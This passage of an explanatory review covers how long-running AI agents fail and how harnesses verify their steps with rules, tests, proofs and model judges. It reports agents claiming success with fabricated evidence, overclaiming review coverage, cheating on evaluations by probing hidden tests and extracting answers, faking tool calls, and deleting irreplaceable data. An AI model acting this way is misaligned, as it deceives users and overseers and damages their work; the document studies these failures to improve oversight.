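Claude, a language model, made all of these judgements, with a separate instance reading each run. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often Claude agreed with human annotators following the same procedure. They compared the origins Claude identified with the decisive steps labelled in Who&When, although the two definitions differ. The two were the same step in 40 of 88 runs and within one step of each other in 52. Claude's origin was earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step relied on. It was later in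 11, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and failed for another reason.

Agreement within one step was 66% on the short runs and 45% on the long ones. The short runs had a median of nine steps, and two random guesses on a nine-step run would land within one step of each other 31% of the time. The comparison is only modest evidence that the exact locations are right, particularly on the long runs, which matter most here.

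The sample is also narrow. Apart from the seven MAST runs, it covers only Magentic-One and teams generated by CaptainAgent, which ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Only 3 of the 95 runs included an action that touched a shared or outside system, so the table probably understates the value of rules on actions for agents that can edit company records, such as the one in the renamed-account run.

### How long an error stays hidden

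*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, fills some of these gaps because it includes successful runs and people checked its labels. It covers 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks whose tests check the final state. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three harnesses, and 1,184 of them failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run and corrected them. Their agreement was between 0.78 and 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both people started from the same draft, which may have raised their agreement.

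For each failed run, the annotators recorded the step of the decisive error, the step of lock-in (the point after which the agent made no correct recovery), and the step where trouble first became visible. The medians were steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The median interval between error and lock-in was one step, and 39% of the errors left no step for recovery, but 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps.

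In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong directory, where it wrote every page of the site. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and the version-control program reported that the directory was not in a repository. Printing the current directory after step 2 would have revealed the problem 21 steps earlier.

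Acting on an unverified assumption, as GPT-5 did here, was the most common cause of a decisive error, at 31%. Lack of knowledge accounted for 24% and ignoring a stated requirement for 15%. Zhao and colleagues judge that in 58% of the failures the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The share ranged from 44% to 80% across the 21 combinations of model and harness. In another run, an agent saw that the program `sudo` was missing and concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder in the required location. It created the folder elsewhere and then verified that folder's access rights. Repeating the check would not have revealed the mistake, because it relied on the agent's assumption about which folder mattered.

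In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Timing may explain part of this gap, since in many failed runs the first signal came after lock-in. Harder tasks may also explain some of it.

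Agents seldom stopped once a run had locked in. Repairing the wrong problem used the most steps, 39% of all those taken after lock-in. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in.

Lock-in is labeled in hindsight, when an agent has failed to recover, so the label doesn't show whether the agent could have recovered. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tests whether recovery was possible by restarting the agent from different points in a failed coding run and estimating how often the continuations succeed. Across 47 runs, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the run, and the point of no return came a median of 6 steps later. In a quarter of the runs, the gap was at least 30 steps, as the chance of success fell slowly.

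This agrees with the log readings, in which decisive errors tend to come early, but such percentages depend on how long an agent continues after its error. Step 10 is 10% of the way through a 98-step run and almost halfway through a run that a stall rule stops at step 22. The number of steps between the error and the point of no return is more useful for deciding how often to check. If that gap is six steps, checking every twenty steps will usually be too late.

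In 40 of the 47 runs, an explicit failure signal appeared after the agent's first edit to the code. In the other seven, the agent failed silently, usually by submitting a patch that did not fix the problem. Checking only for error messages would have missed those runs, but a test that reproduced the original bug could have caught them.

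## Checking steps with rules, tests and proofs

Fixed rules, software tests and proof checkers don't rely on a model's judgment. These checks range from a type check that takes microseconds to a formal proof that an agent may need days to write. A designer would normally start with the quickest checks and add others where those miss errors.

Consider an agent that moves 20,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. For each customer, it reads the old record, converts the fields and writes the result. Customer 4471 has a balance of $125.00, which the new database stores as 12,500 cents. The harness could run six checks on this work, listed here roughly in order of cost:

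| Check | Condition tested | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and type | The balance is a whole number and the country is on the list of allowed codes | A balance written as "125.00" | A balance of 1,250 cents |
| Precondition | Before the write, the new database has no record 4471 | A second copy created by a retry | A wrong value in the first copy |
| Recorded source | Each value points to a tool result about customer 4471, and converting that result gives the value | An invented phone number | A phone number that was already wrong in the old database |
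| Re-reading | After the write, record 4471 matches what the agent meant to write, and no other record has changed | A long name that the database cut short | A wrong value that the agent meant to write |
| Software test | Both databases have the same number of customers and the same total balance | A skipped customer | Two customers with each other's balances |
| Proof | For every valid old record, converting it and converting it back gives the original | A conversion that loses data only in rare cases | A conversion that swaps day and month, if the reverse conversion swaps them back |

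The precondition only works if the database treats the check and the write as one operation. Otherwise another program could create record 4471 after the check but before the write.

To check the recorded source, the harness has to look up the tool result itself, because an agent that invents a phone number can also invent a reference for it. This provenance check suited many of the failures Wang and colleagues traced.

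The harness has to re-read the data with a new request to the database, because it is checking whether the write tool's report of success is true. Like ThinkingBox's grader, it also has to check records the agent wasn't asked to change. The check can cause false alarms if the database takes a few seconds to show new data.

The software test in the table is weak because it compares totals. Comparing balances customer by customer would catch the swap with little extra work.

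### VReAct and its pilot study

Many agents follow a design called ReAct, in which a model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. The same model also decides whether its result is good enough. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) argues that such an agent has no way to decline a task. When it gets stuck, it keeps acting until it runs out of budget.

Their design adapts the V-model from software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a stage of testing. An agent's work has three levels, each with its own verifier: the original request, its division into subtasks, and the single step. In the migration, the unit verifier would check one written record. The integration verifier would check whether the parts fit together, for example whether every migrated order belongs to a migrated customer. The acceptance verifier would compare the finished migration with the company's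 request.

An ordinary program, the controller, enforces every verdict. It sends rejected work back to the level where the fault arose and allows a fixed number of retries. If the retries run out, the controller stops the run and reports which level failed, so every run ends with either an accepted answer or a reported failure, however the model behaves.

Each verifier first applies deterministic rules, which Afoud and Wu call gates. A judge can then examine whatever passes. The design also includes a ledger that stores each accepted result with the condition it met and a pointer to the evidence, much like the recorded source in the migration. Afoud and Wu have not yet built the ledger or the integration verifier.

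Their pilot tested the other two verifiers on five questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several linked lookups, in this case four. Each question normally came with twenty paragraphs, about four of which contained the evidence. The small model Llama 3.1 8B filled every role in all five configurations:

| Configuration | Runs | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 10 |
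| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Gates, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Gates, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The agents without gates never submitted an answer. Half of their runs reached a 12-step limit. In the other half, which had no step limit, the agent kept calling the same tool until the model provider cut it off.

The gates rejected 24 results, and in eight cases the agent then produced a different answer that passed. The judges rejected three results, and the agent replaced one of them with an answer that passed. Afoud and Wu call the gates free, which is true of the check itself, but each retry uses model calls.

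Comparing the first and third configurations doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because the configurations with gates also had three controls on the agent's loop, called guards. One guard blocks a repeated action and returns the earlier result with a warning, which alone may have prevented the endless tool calls. Afoud and Wu acknowledge this and plan to test gates and guards separately.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the second pass of the configuration with gates and no planner repeated the first exactly. Its eight correct answers in ten runs therefore amount to four in five. Afoud and Wu also report identical passes for the configuration with gates and a planner, but it got only one correct answer in total, and two identical passes would give an even number.

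Planning lowered accuracy in this pilot. Agents that carried out a plan were correct in 1 of 12 runs, compared with 12 of 15 for agents that had gates but no plan. In one failed run, the second subtask returned a person's name, but the third treated it as a region and looked for someone who had explored its coast. Every intermediate result passed the gates because it was non-empty, had the expected type and appeared in a retrieved paragraph. An integration rule that compared the type one subtask returned with the type the next one needed would have stopped the run at this mismatch.

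Afoud and Wu limit their claim to short tasks, one model tier and one kind of task, and they draw no statistical conclusions. They also expected to study wrong answers that look right, but the small model never produced any. In informal runs with larger models, agents finished with fluent wrong answers, and a judge rejected some that every gate had accepted. The pilot is therefore better evidence that simple controls can stop a weak agent from looping than that they can make a strong agent correct on a long task.

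Afoud and Wu recommend running a judge during development and turning the errors it repeatedly catches into rules, advice that doesn't depend on their numerical results. Their own judge made only one correction, for an agent that had submitted placeholder text as its answer, and they later found that three lines of code could catch the same mistake.

### What a proof checker certifies

A test covers the cases someone tried, while a proof can cover every case its statement describes. A proof assistant such as Lean requires the statement and the proof to be in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each inference follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

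*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check an agent's work on the Busy Beaver problem. The problem is to find how long a Turing machine of a given size, starting on a blank tape, can run before it halts. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table. For about 1,100 machines with six states, nobody yet knows whether they halt. The agent, built on Google's Gemini models, looks for rules that compress many machine steps into one.

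A machine called Antihydra, which researchers already knew, shows how this works. Write A(a, b) for a certain tape that contains a ones, a zero and then b ones. When b is even, one rule says

A(a, b) → A(a + 2, 3b/2 + 2)

The rule takes A(2, 8) directly to A(4, 14), replacing 111 steps of the machine.

The agent first simulates a machine for five million steps and writes a program that predicts the changes it observed. For Antihydra, such a program could match every observation and still be wrong. When b is odd, the machine normally removes one of the a ones, so a program based only on those cases would predict −1 ones when a is zero, whereas the real machine halts. This case might not occur in billions of steps, so testing against longer recordings may never reveal the mistake. The agent can find it by starting the simulator from a tape it chooses.

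In Lean, the agent has to prove from the machine's table that each rule holds, meaning that the machine gets from any tape matching the rule's left side to the matching tape on the right. The faulty rule for odd b can't be proved, because it fails when a is zero. The agent must also prove that the rules form a closed system, meaning that at the starting tape and after every rule, either the machine halts or a rule applies. Together these proofs show that the rules describe the machine's whole run.

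A failed proof often means that the statement is wrong, so the agent is allowed to add a missing condition or a new rule. It is not allowed to change the definition of the machine or the starting tape, because it could then prove a statement about an easier machine instead.

The system proved rules for 26 machines, 11 of which had no documented analysis. For each of those 11, the proofs reduce the question of whether the machine halts to an arithmetic question that remains open.

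### What a proof leaves unchecked

Lean certifies that a proof establishes its formal statement. It cannot certify that the statement says what its author meant.

The migration agent could run into this problem with dates. If the conversion swaps day and month and the reverse conversion swaps them back, the theorem that every record comes back unchanged after the round trip is true, even though the new database contains wrong dates.

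A statement can also be true only because no real case meets its condition. For example, the theorem might apply only to records with two-letter country codes, while the old database uses three-letter codes. The theorem would then hold for any conversion, even a wrong one. Even a well-chosen theorem about the conversion doesn't show that the database saved the result, so the harness would still need to re-read the record.

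Dos Santos and colleagues guarded against such problems in a second stage, where another agent worked on the remaining machines. The agent's instructions describe an audit that rejects both rules with contradictory conditions and proofs that reach their supposed starting point in zero machine steps. The audit also looks for misuse of subtraction. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a rule that ignores this can hide a missing case. Software confirms that the original definitions are unchanged and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

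Someone still has to read the Lean statement. The paper says the researchers validated all the final statements by hand, but its results table marks several machines from the earlier literature as not checked by hand. The 11 new machines don't have that mark.

### Tests that reject correct work

Programming tests have a similar weakness, because they may require something that wasn't part of the task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines this in a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that other functions still work.

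OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found that 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. One task required a code-analysis tool to read Python type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution with a different function name failed before its behavior was tested.

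In another 18.8%, the tests checked for more than the description covered. One description mentioned only a missing solution to an equation, but the original developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests checked all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A system that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the apparent room for improvement may therefore have come from faulty problems.

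Some models passed faulty tests because they had memorized the answer. One problem required a parameter called `edit_only` that its description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Passing such a problem may reflect familiarity with the published fix more than programming skill.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Careful review beforehand may not prevent these faults, since three engineers had independently reviewed each problem when OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified.

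False alarms cause more trouble when a harness uses tests during a run. If a check wrongly rejects one correct step in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 correct steps is 63%. Retrying may not help, because a fixed rule rejects the same output every time. The agent may then give up on correct work, or change it until it passes the faulty check.

### Tests that accept work nobody wanted

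An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. The migration agent could make the customer counts match by adding blank records. A programming agent might find the expected answer in its environment and copy it.

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

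The treatment of these attempts changed the model's 50% time horizon enormously:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures makes more sense for someone deciding whether to use an agent, because an agent that cheats passes the test without doing the work the test was supposed to confirm.

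This remedy depends on detecting the cheating. Testers can also try to prevent it by keeping hidden tests and reference solutions away from the agent, but this can be difficult. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat, but it did not measure the effect of clearer instructions.

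Another safeguard is to keep evidence of the model's intentions. METR credits OpenAI with not training models against their written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on them to conceal their plans. METR also warns that a later fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret, because models might have learned to hide it better.

The log may be unreliable if the agent can alter it. OpenAI agents hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. METR's investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A harness that checks an agent against its log should therefore write the log where the agent can't access it.

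### Claims about work the agent did not do

An agent can also mislead its user by claiming work it never did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) call this overclaiming in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as a billing program or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection fitted within the context limits of the commercial models, and the researchers instructed each agent to report the scope of its review.

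The researchers measured coverage from the record of tool calls, without using a model. A file counted as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in a tool result. Even by this lenient standard, the agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the final report with the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate of these two outcomes ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

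These false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users knew that part of the work remained.

In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agents to delegate work to subagents or forbade it. Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 87% to 97%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the agents disclosed the gaps less often, and the share with a misleading report rose from 81% to 94%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs.

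Training has not removed the problem. After o3 made false claims, OpenAI began training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet 94% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. The experiment did not test a version of GPT-5.6 without this training, so the training may still have helped.

The rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. The researchers used only five scenarios, developed them mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and found that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce overclaiming.

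A working system could also use the coverage measurement as a check. If the migration agent reports that it re-read all 20,000 records, the harness can count the distinct customer numbers in the results of the agent's read requests. If there are only 14,000, the harness can reject the report and list the missing customers.

Such a count measures what entered the agent's context, not whether the agent checked it. Among runs that touched every file, 18% read less than half of the lines. Agents that had seen all the evidence for a planted defect still failed to report it 17% of the time. In a follow-up test, the researchers gave a model a single file containing a faulty mathematical proof and asked it to approve the proof. The runs that approved it had restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line.

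## Checking steps with a language model as judge

Software can easily track which records an agent has opened, but it has trouble judging whether the agent's next command is sensible. Suppose the migration agent finds that a thousand records failed to copy, and it proposes to delete the new database and start again. The command passes simple rules because it has the right format and names an existing database. Whether it is a good idea depends on what caused the failures and how much work would be lost. A language model acting as judge can weigh these factors, though it can also get the answer wrong.

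A judge's instructions specify what it reads and returns. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, includes a full set of these instructions. The judge receives the original task, the commands already run, the current state of the terminal and a proposed action, but not the reasoning the agent wrote before proposing it. It returns a short reason, a prediction of what the command will change, and a score from 0 to 10. An invalid or destructive action scores 0, and one that makes useful progress but leaves much to do scores 5 or 6. An unsupported claim to have finished scores at most 2. A harness can run the action if its score is high enough, or compare the scores of several actions.

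### Scoring outcomes and scoring steps

Early verifiers scored finished answers, which is called outcome scoring. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to predict whether a written solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, then used it to pick one solution from many. Labels for outcome scoring are easy to produce because they require only the right answer, but they don't show where a long solution went wrong. A solution can also reach the right answer through faulty steps. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had people mark the individual steps of solutions and trained a verifier to score each step, which is called process scoring. This verifier picked correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers.

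The difference also matters when developers train agents by reinforcement learning. In GRPO, a common method, a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from the differences between their rewards. If every attempt fails, an outcome reward gives them all zero and the model learns nothing. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) adds a process reward based on fixed rules, which check, for example, whether an equation the agent wrote is numerically true. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several linked facts, the small model Qwen3.5-4B reached 60.2% accuracy with this training and 57.7% with outcome rewards alone. But a true equation may be irrelevant to the question. A judge can also assess relevance, though its verdicts are less certain.

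### Rare errors and false alarms

Because most steps in a long task are right, most of the steps a judge rejects can be right too, even if the judge is fairly accurate. Take a task of 100 steps in which the agent gets each step wrong with probability e = 1%. The judge catches 80% of wrong steps, so its miss rate m is 20%, and it wrongly rejects f = 5% of right steps. Among 10,000 proposed steps, 100 are wrong, and the judge rejects 80 of them. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 right steps, so 80 of its 575 rejections, or 14%, are correct.

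A harness that stopped at the first alarm would be useless, because only 0.3% of runs would get through 100 steps without one. Suppose instead that it discards each rejected step and asks the agent for another until the judge accepts. The probability that an accepted step is wrong is then

em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f))

which is 0.21% here. The chance of getting all 100 steps right rises from 37% to 81%. The false alarms do little harm because the replacement for a right step is itself right 99% of the time. They are also cheap, since the agent needs only about six extra samples over the whole run. Misses matter far more. Removing every false alarm would raise success only to 82%, whereas catching 90% of errors would raise it to 90%.

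This result assumes that the harness can discard a step before it has any effect, and that each new sample is independent of the rejected one. If the 1% consists of steps on which the agent gives the same wrong answer every time, resampling never finds the right one, and success stays at 37%. The result also assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the agent's, which is not true when the two share a false belief.

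Finally, a rejection must not make the agent's work worse. Many systems show the agent the judge's criticism and ask it to revise the step, and the agent may then replace a correct step with a wrong one. Even if the agent fixes every error the judge catches, these revisions add more errors than they remove when the agent spoils more than 16% of the correct steps that the judge rejects.

### What judges find in real runs

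The 80% and 5% in this example are invented. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied how well judges find real mistakes, using 2,518 runs on the benchmarks SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and BixBench (data analysis in biology).

The researchers counted a step as a mistake if the agent committed to something that changed the state of the task, beyond just reading a file, if the decision was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and if it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. For SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the researchers took labels for the remaining steps from existing collections and checked them. On BixBench,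 the annotators could see a model's suggestions, which may have influenced them despite instructions to check every step themselves.

The labels show that errors are far from independent. On SWE-bench, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, compared with 40.4% after a wrong one. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the difference may arise only because some runs were harder than others. To the extent that one mistake causes the next, catching the first helps more than the 100-step calculation suggests. But about 43% of failed runs had no single decisive mistake, so a judge that looks for one would be of little help in those runs.

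Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark called Traverse from 1,423 of these runs. They gave each complete run to six models and asked for the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. The table shows how well the models detected that a run contained a mistake, whether or not they identified the right step. Precision is the share of flagged runs that contained a mistake, and recall is the share of runs with a mistake that the model flagged. The last row shows the result of flagging every run, calculated from the share of runs in the benchmark that contain a mistake.

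| Judge | SWE-bench: precision / recall | Terminal-Bench: precision / recall | BixBench: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% / 71% | 81% / 97% | 67% / 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65% / 62% | 83% / 93% | 86% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% / 32% | 84% / 92% | 100% / 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% / 82% | 79% / 98% | 81% / 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% / 66% | 79% / 92% | 63% / 68% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 58% / 74% | 80% / 84% | 69% / 71% |
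| Flag every run | 51% / 100% | 75% / 100% | 37% / 100% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it. They cite F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of up to 88% on Terminal-Bench, but this is only slightly above the 86% that flagging every run would score. On SWE-bench, flagging every run would score 68%, and only GPT-5.5 did better, with 70%. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the flawed runs but also flagged about four in five of the runs without a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 missed two-thirds of the flawed runs on SWE-bench. The judges did clearly better than flagging every run only on BixBench, whose runs are much shorter.

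Locating the mistake was harder still. The best judge named the exact step in 27% of the flawed runs on SWE-bench, 32% on Terminal-Bench and 63% on BixBench. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 22% of the SWE-bench runs and came within three steps in 49%. Coming within three steps may be close enough for a developer reading a log, but a harness that blocks actions would block the wrong one whenever the judge missed the exact step.

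These rates can't replace the 80% and 5% in the worked example, because they describe verdicts on whole runs. The judges also read what happened after each step, which a judge working during a run can't do.

A judge that checks only whether a step advances the task can also miss harm. In a separate audit, a model flagged 65 unsafe actions. Three-quarters of these were irreversible, and 54% were in steps labeled correct. In one run, an agent that needed disk space cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark still scored the run as solved. A harness needs a separate check for harm, even for steps the judge rates as useful.

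### Training a small model to find mistakes

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, to label every step of a run. They started with the open model Qwen3-4B-Thinking and used labelled runs from SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The labels showed which steps were wrong but not why, so the researchers gave them to Gemini 3 Flash, had it explain each step, and kept only the analyses whose verdicts matched the labels. Scout first learned to reproduce these analyses for 1,904 runs. It then wrote four analyses of its own for each run, and reinforcement learning rewarded verdicts that matched the labels.

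Only about 9% of the labelled steps were wrong, which made it easy to choose a bad reward. Let R_c be the share of right steps that the verifier accepts and R_i the share of wrong steps that it catches. If the reward were the average of the two, a verifier that accepted everything would score 0.5 without finding a single mistake. Rahman and colleagues multiply them instead, so that accepting everything or rejecting everything gives zero. For a run that contains a mistake, the full reward is

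r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · v

where v is 1 if the verifier recognises that the run contains a mistake and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a run has 20 right steps and 4 wrong ones, and the verifier accepts 18 of the right steps and catches 3 of the wrong ones. It earns 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.3, or 0.77. The v term gives Scout something to learn from before it can identify any individual mistake. For a run without mistakes, the researchers replace the product with 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise.

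When Scout chose among five finished attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the chosen attempts succeeded 90.2% of the time. Attempts chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 84.3% of the time, and single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81.8% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, with about three attempts per task, Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time, compared with 77.4% for Gemini 3 Flash's choices and between 75.6% and 76.8% for single attempts by three agents. On BixBench, which Scout was not trained on, using Scout to choose attempts raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%.

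Scout matches or beats much larger verifiers, a good result for such a small model, but the margins are thin. It leads Gemini 3 Flash by three tasks out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five out of 89 on Terminal-Bench. Scout had also trained on runs from these two benchmarks, which may explain part of its lead. A verifier can also choose a good attempt without knowing where the bad ones went wrong. Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the larger models too, but they don't give its accuracy in the text.

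### Comparing actions before one runs

Scout's test came after the attempts had finished, too late to prevent a harmful command. In *Mid-Harness*, the judge acts before each command. The agent proposes eight actions from the same history, and the harness runs only the one the judge picks. Because one action always runs, a judge with many false alarms can't halt the agent.

Kang and colleagues tested this with TMAX-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters trained for command-line work. They ran it three times on each of 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite:

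| How the harness chose the action | Average success |
|---|---|
| One proposal, no judge | 50.0% |
| First of eight proposals in a valid format | 49.7% |
| TMAX-9B picked from a list of all eight | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B scored each proposal separately | 52.4% |
| TMAX-9B compared proposals in pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B, trained as a judge, compared them in pairs | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol picked from a list of all eight | 68.0% |

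Proposing more actions did not help without a good way to choose among them. With GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the same agent gained 18 points, so its proposals often included a better action than the one it would have taken. But if the budget allows GPT-5.6 Sol to judge every step, it may also be worth having it do the whole task.

The gains from TMAX-9B judging its own proposals are less certain. The 95% interval on the improvement is −0.7 to 10.2 points for the untrained judge that compared pairs, and 1.4 to 12.9 points for the trained judge.

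Kang and colleagues trained that judge on about 117,000 comparisons written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On separate tasks, its first choice then matched GPT-5.6 Sol's in 58% of situations, up from 39% before training. Agreement fell from 68% in the first four turns of a run to 54% in turns 17 to 32. Another model reviewed the remaining disagreements. In two-thirds of those it considered clear failures, the judge was wrong about what a command would do or whether it could run. A check made after a command runs can observe the effect that a judge acting beforehand has to predict.

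Comparing pairs also takes a lot of computation. When all eight proposals differ, each step requires 22 to 25 calls to the judge. The untrained judge wrote about 126,000 tokens per run when comparing pairs, compared with 600 when it picked from a list. Having the judge return only a letter, without reasons, cut the total cost by more than a fifth. This slightly raised TMAX-9B's success but lowered success for the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions. Extra judging didn't reliably improve success. When the trained judge compared each pair five times, success fell from 57.1% to 53.4%.

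### Sending the criticism back to the agent

*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge in the way the 100-step calculation left out. Its agent handles customer requests, where one wrong refund can ruin the task. Before each action runs, a judge called the critic accepts or rejects it. If the critic rejects the action, the agent reads the explanation and can revise it.

An action is valid only if it has none of the three faults the critic checks for. A hallucination is an action based on invented or unsupported information, such as an order number the customer never gave. A domain violation breaks a business rule, for example by refunding an item after the deadline. The third fault is using the wrong tool, such as cancelling an order the customer wanted to exchange.

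To make training data, Saeidi and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B five times on each of 500 retail tasks. A group of models then labelled every action. Each model checked for one kind of fault, and another combined their findings. These models could use information hidden from the agent, such as the correct sequence of actions. The critics, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to give the same verdicts and explanations using only the information the agent had at the time.

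The researchers then paired different critics with Qwen3-32B and averaged single-attempt success and pass^4 (success in all four of four attempts) over four kinds of customer service:

| Critic | Average success | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.1% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| Trained critic, 4 billion parameters | 31.8% | 15.9% |
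| Trained critic, 8 billion parameters | 30.4% | 19.5% |

All three untrained critics made the agent worse. GPT-4.1 rejected about two-thirds of the right actions it judged (46.8% of all judged actions were right but rejected, and 24.0% were right and accepted). In the 100-step calculation, a critic with that false-alarm rate would still raise success from 37% to 55%, because the harness draws another sample after each rejection. In Saeidi and colleagues' experiments, the agent instead had to respond to criticism of actions that were already right. They attribute the decline to the needless revisions and longer conversations that followed.

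The 8-billion-parameter critic rejected only about 15% of correct actions. Neither trained critic noticeably raised average success, but both raised pass^4, so the agent's successes were more concentrated on tasks it completed every time.

Results were mixed when the researchers also trained the agent on successful runs that included the critic's comments. Adding the 8-billion-parameter critic to a trained agent of the same size raised pass^4 on telecom tasks from 11.1% to 27.8%, but there were only 18 such tasks, so the increase was from two tasks to five. On retail tasks, the only kind used in training, adding the critic lowered pass^4 from 14.8% to 13.0%.

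### Self-correction without outside feedback

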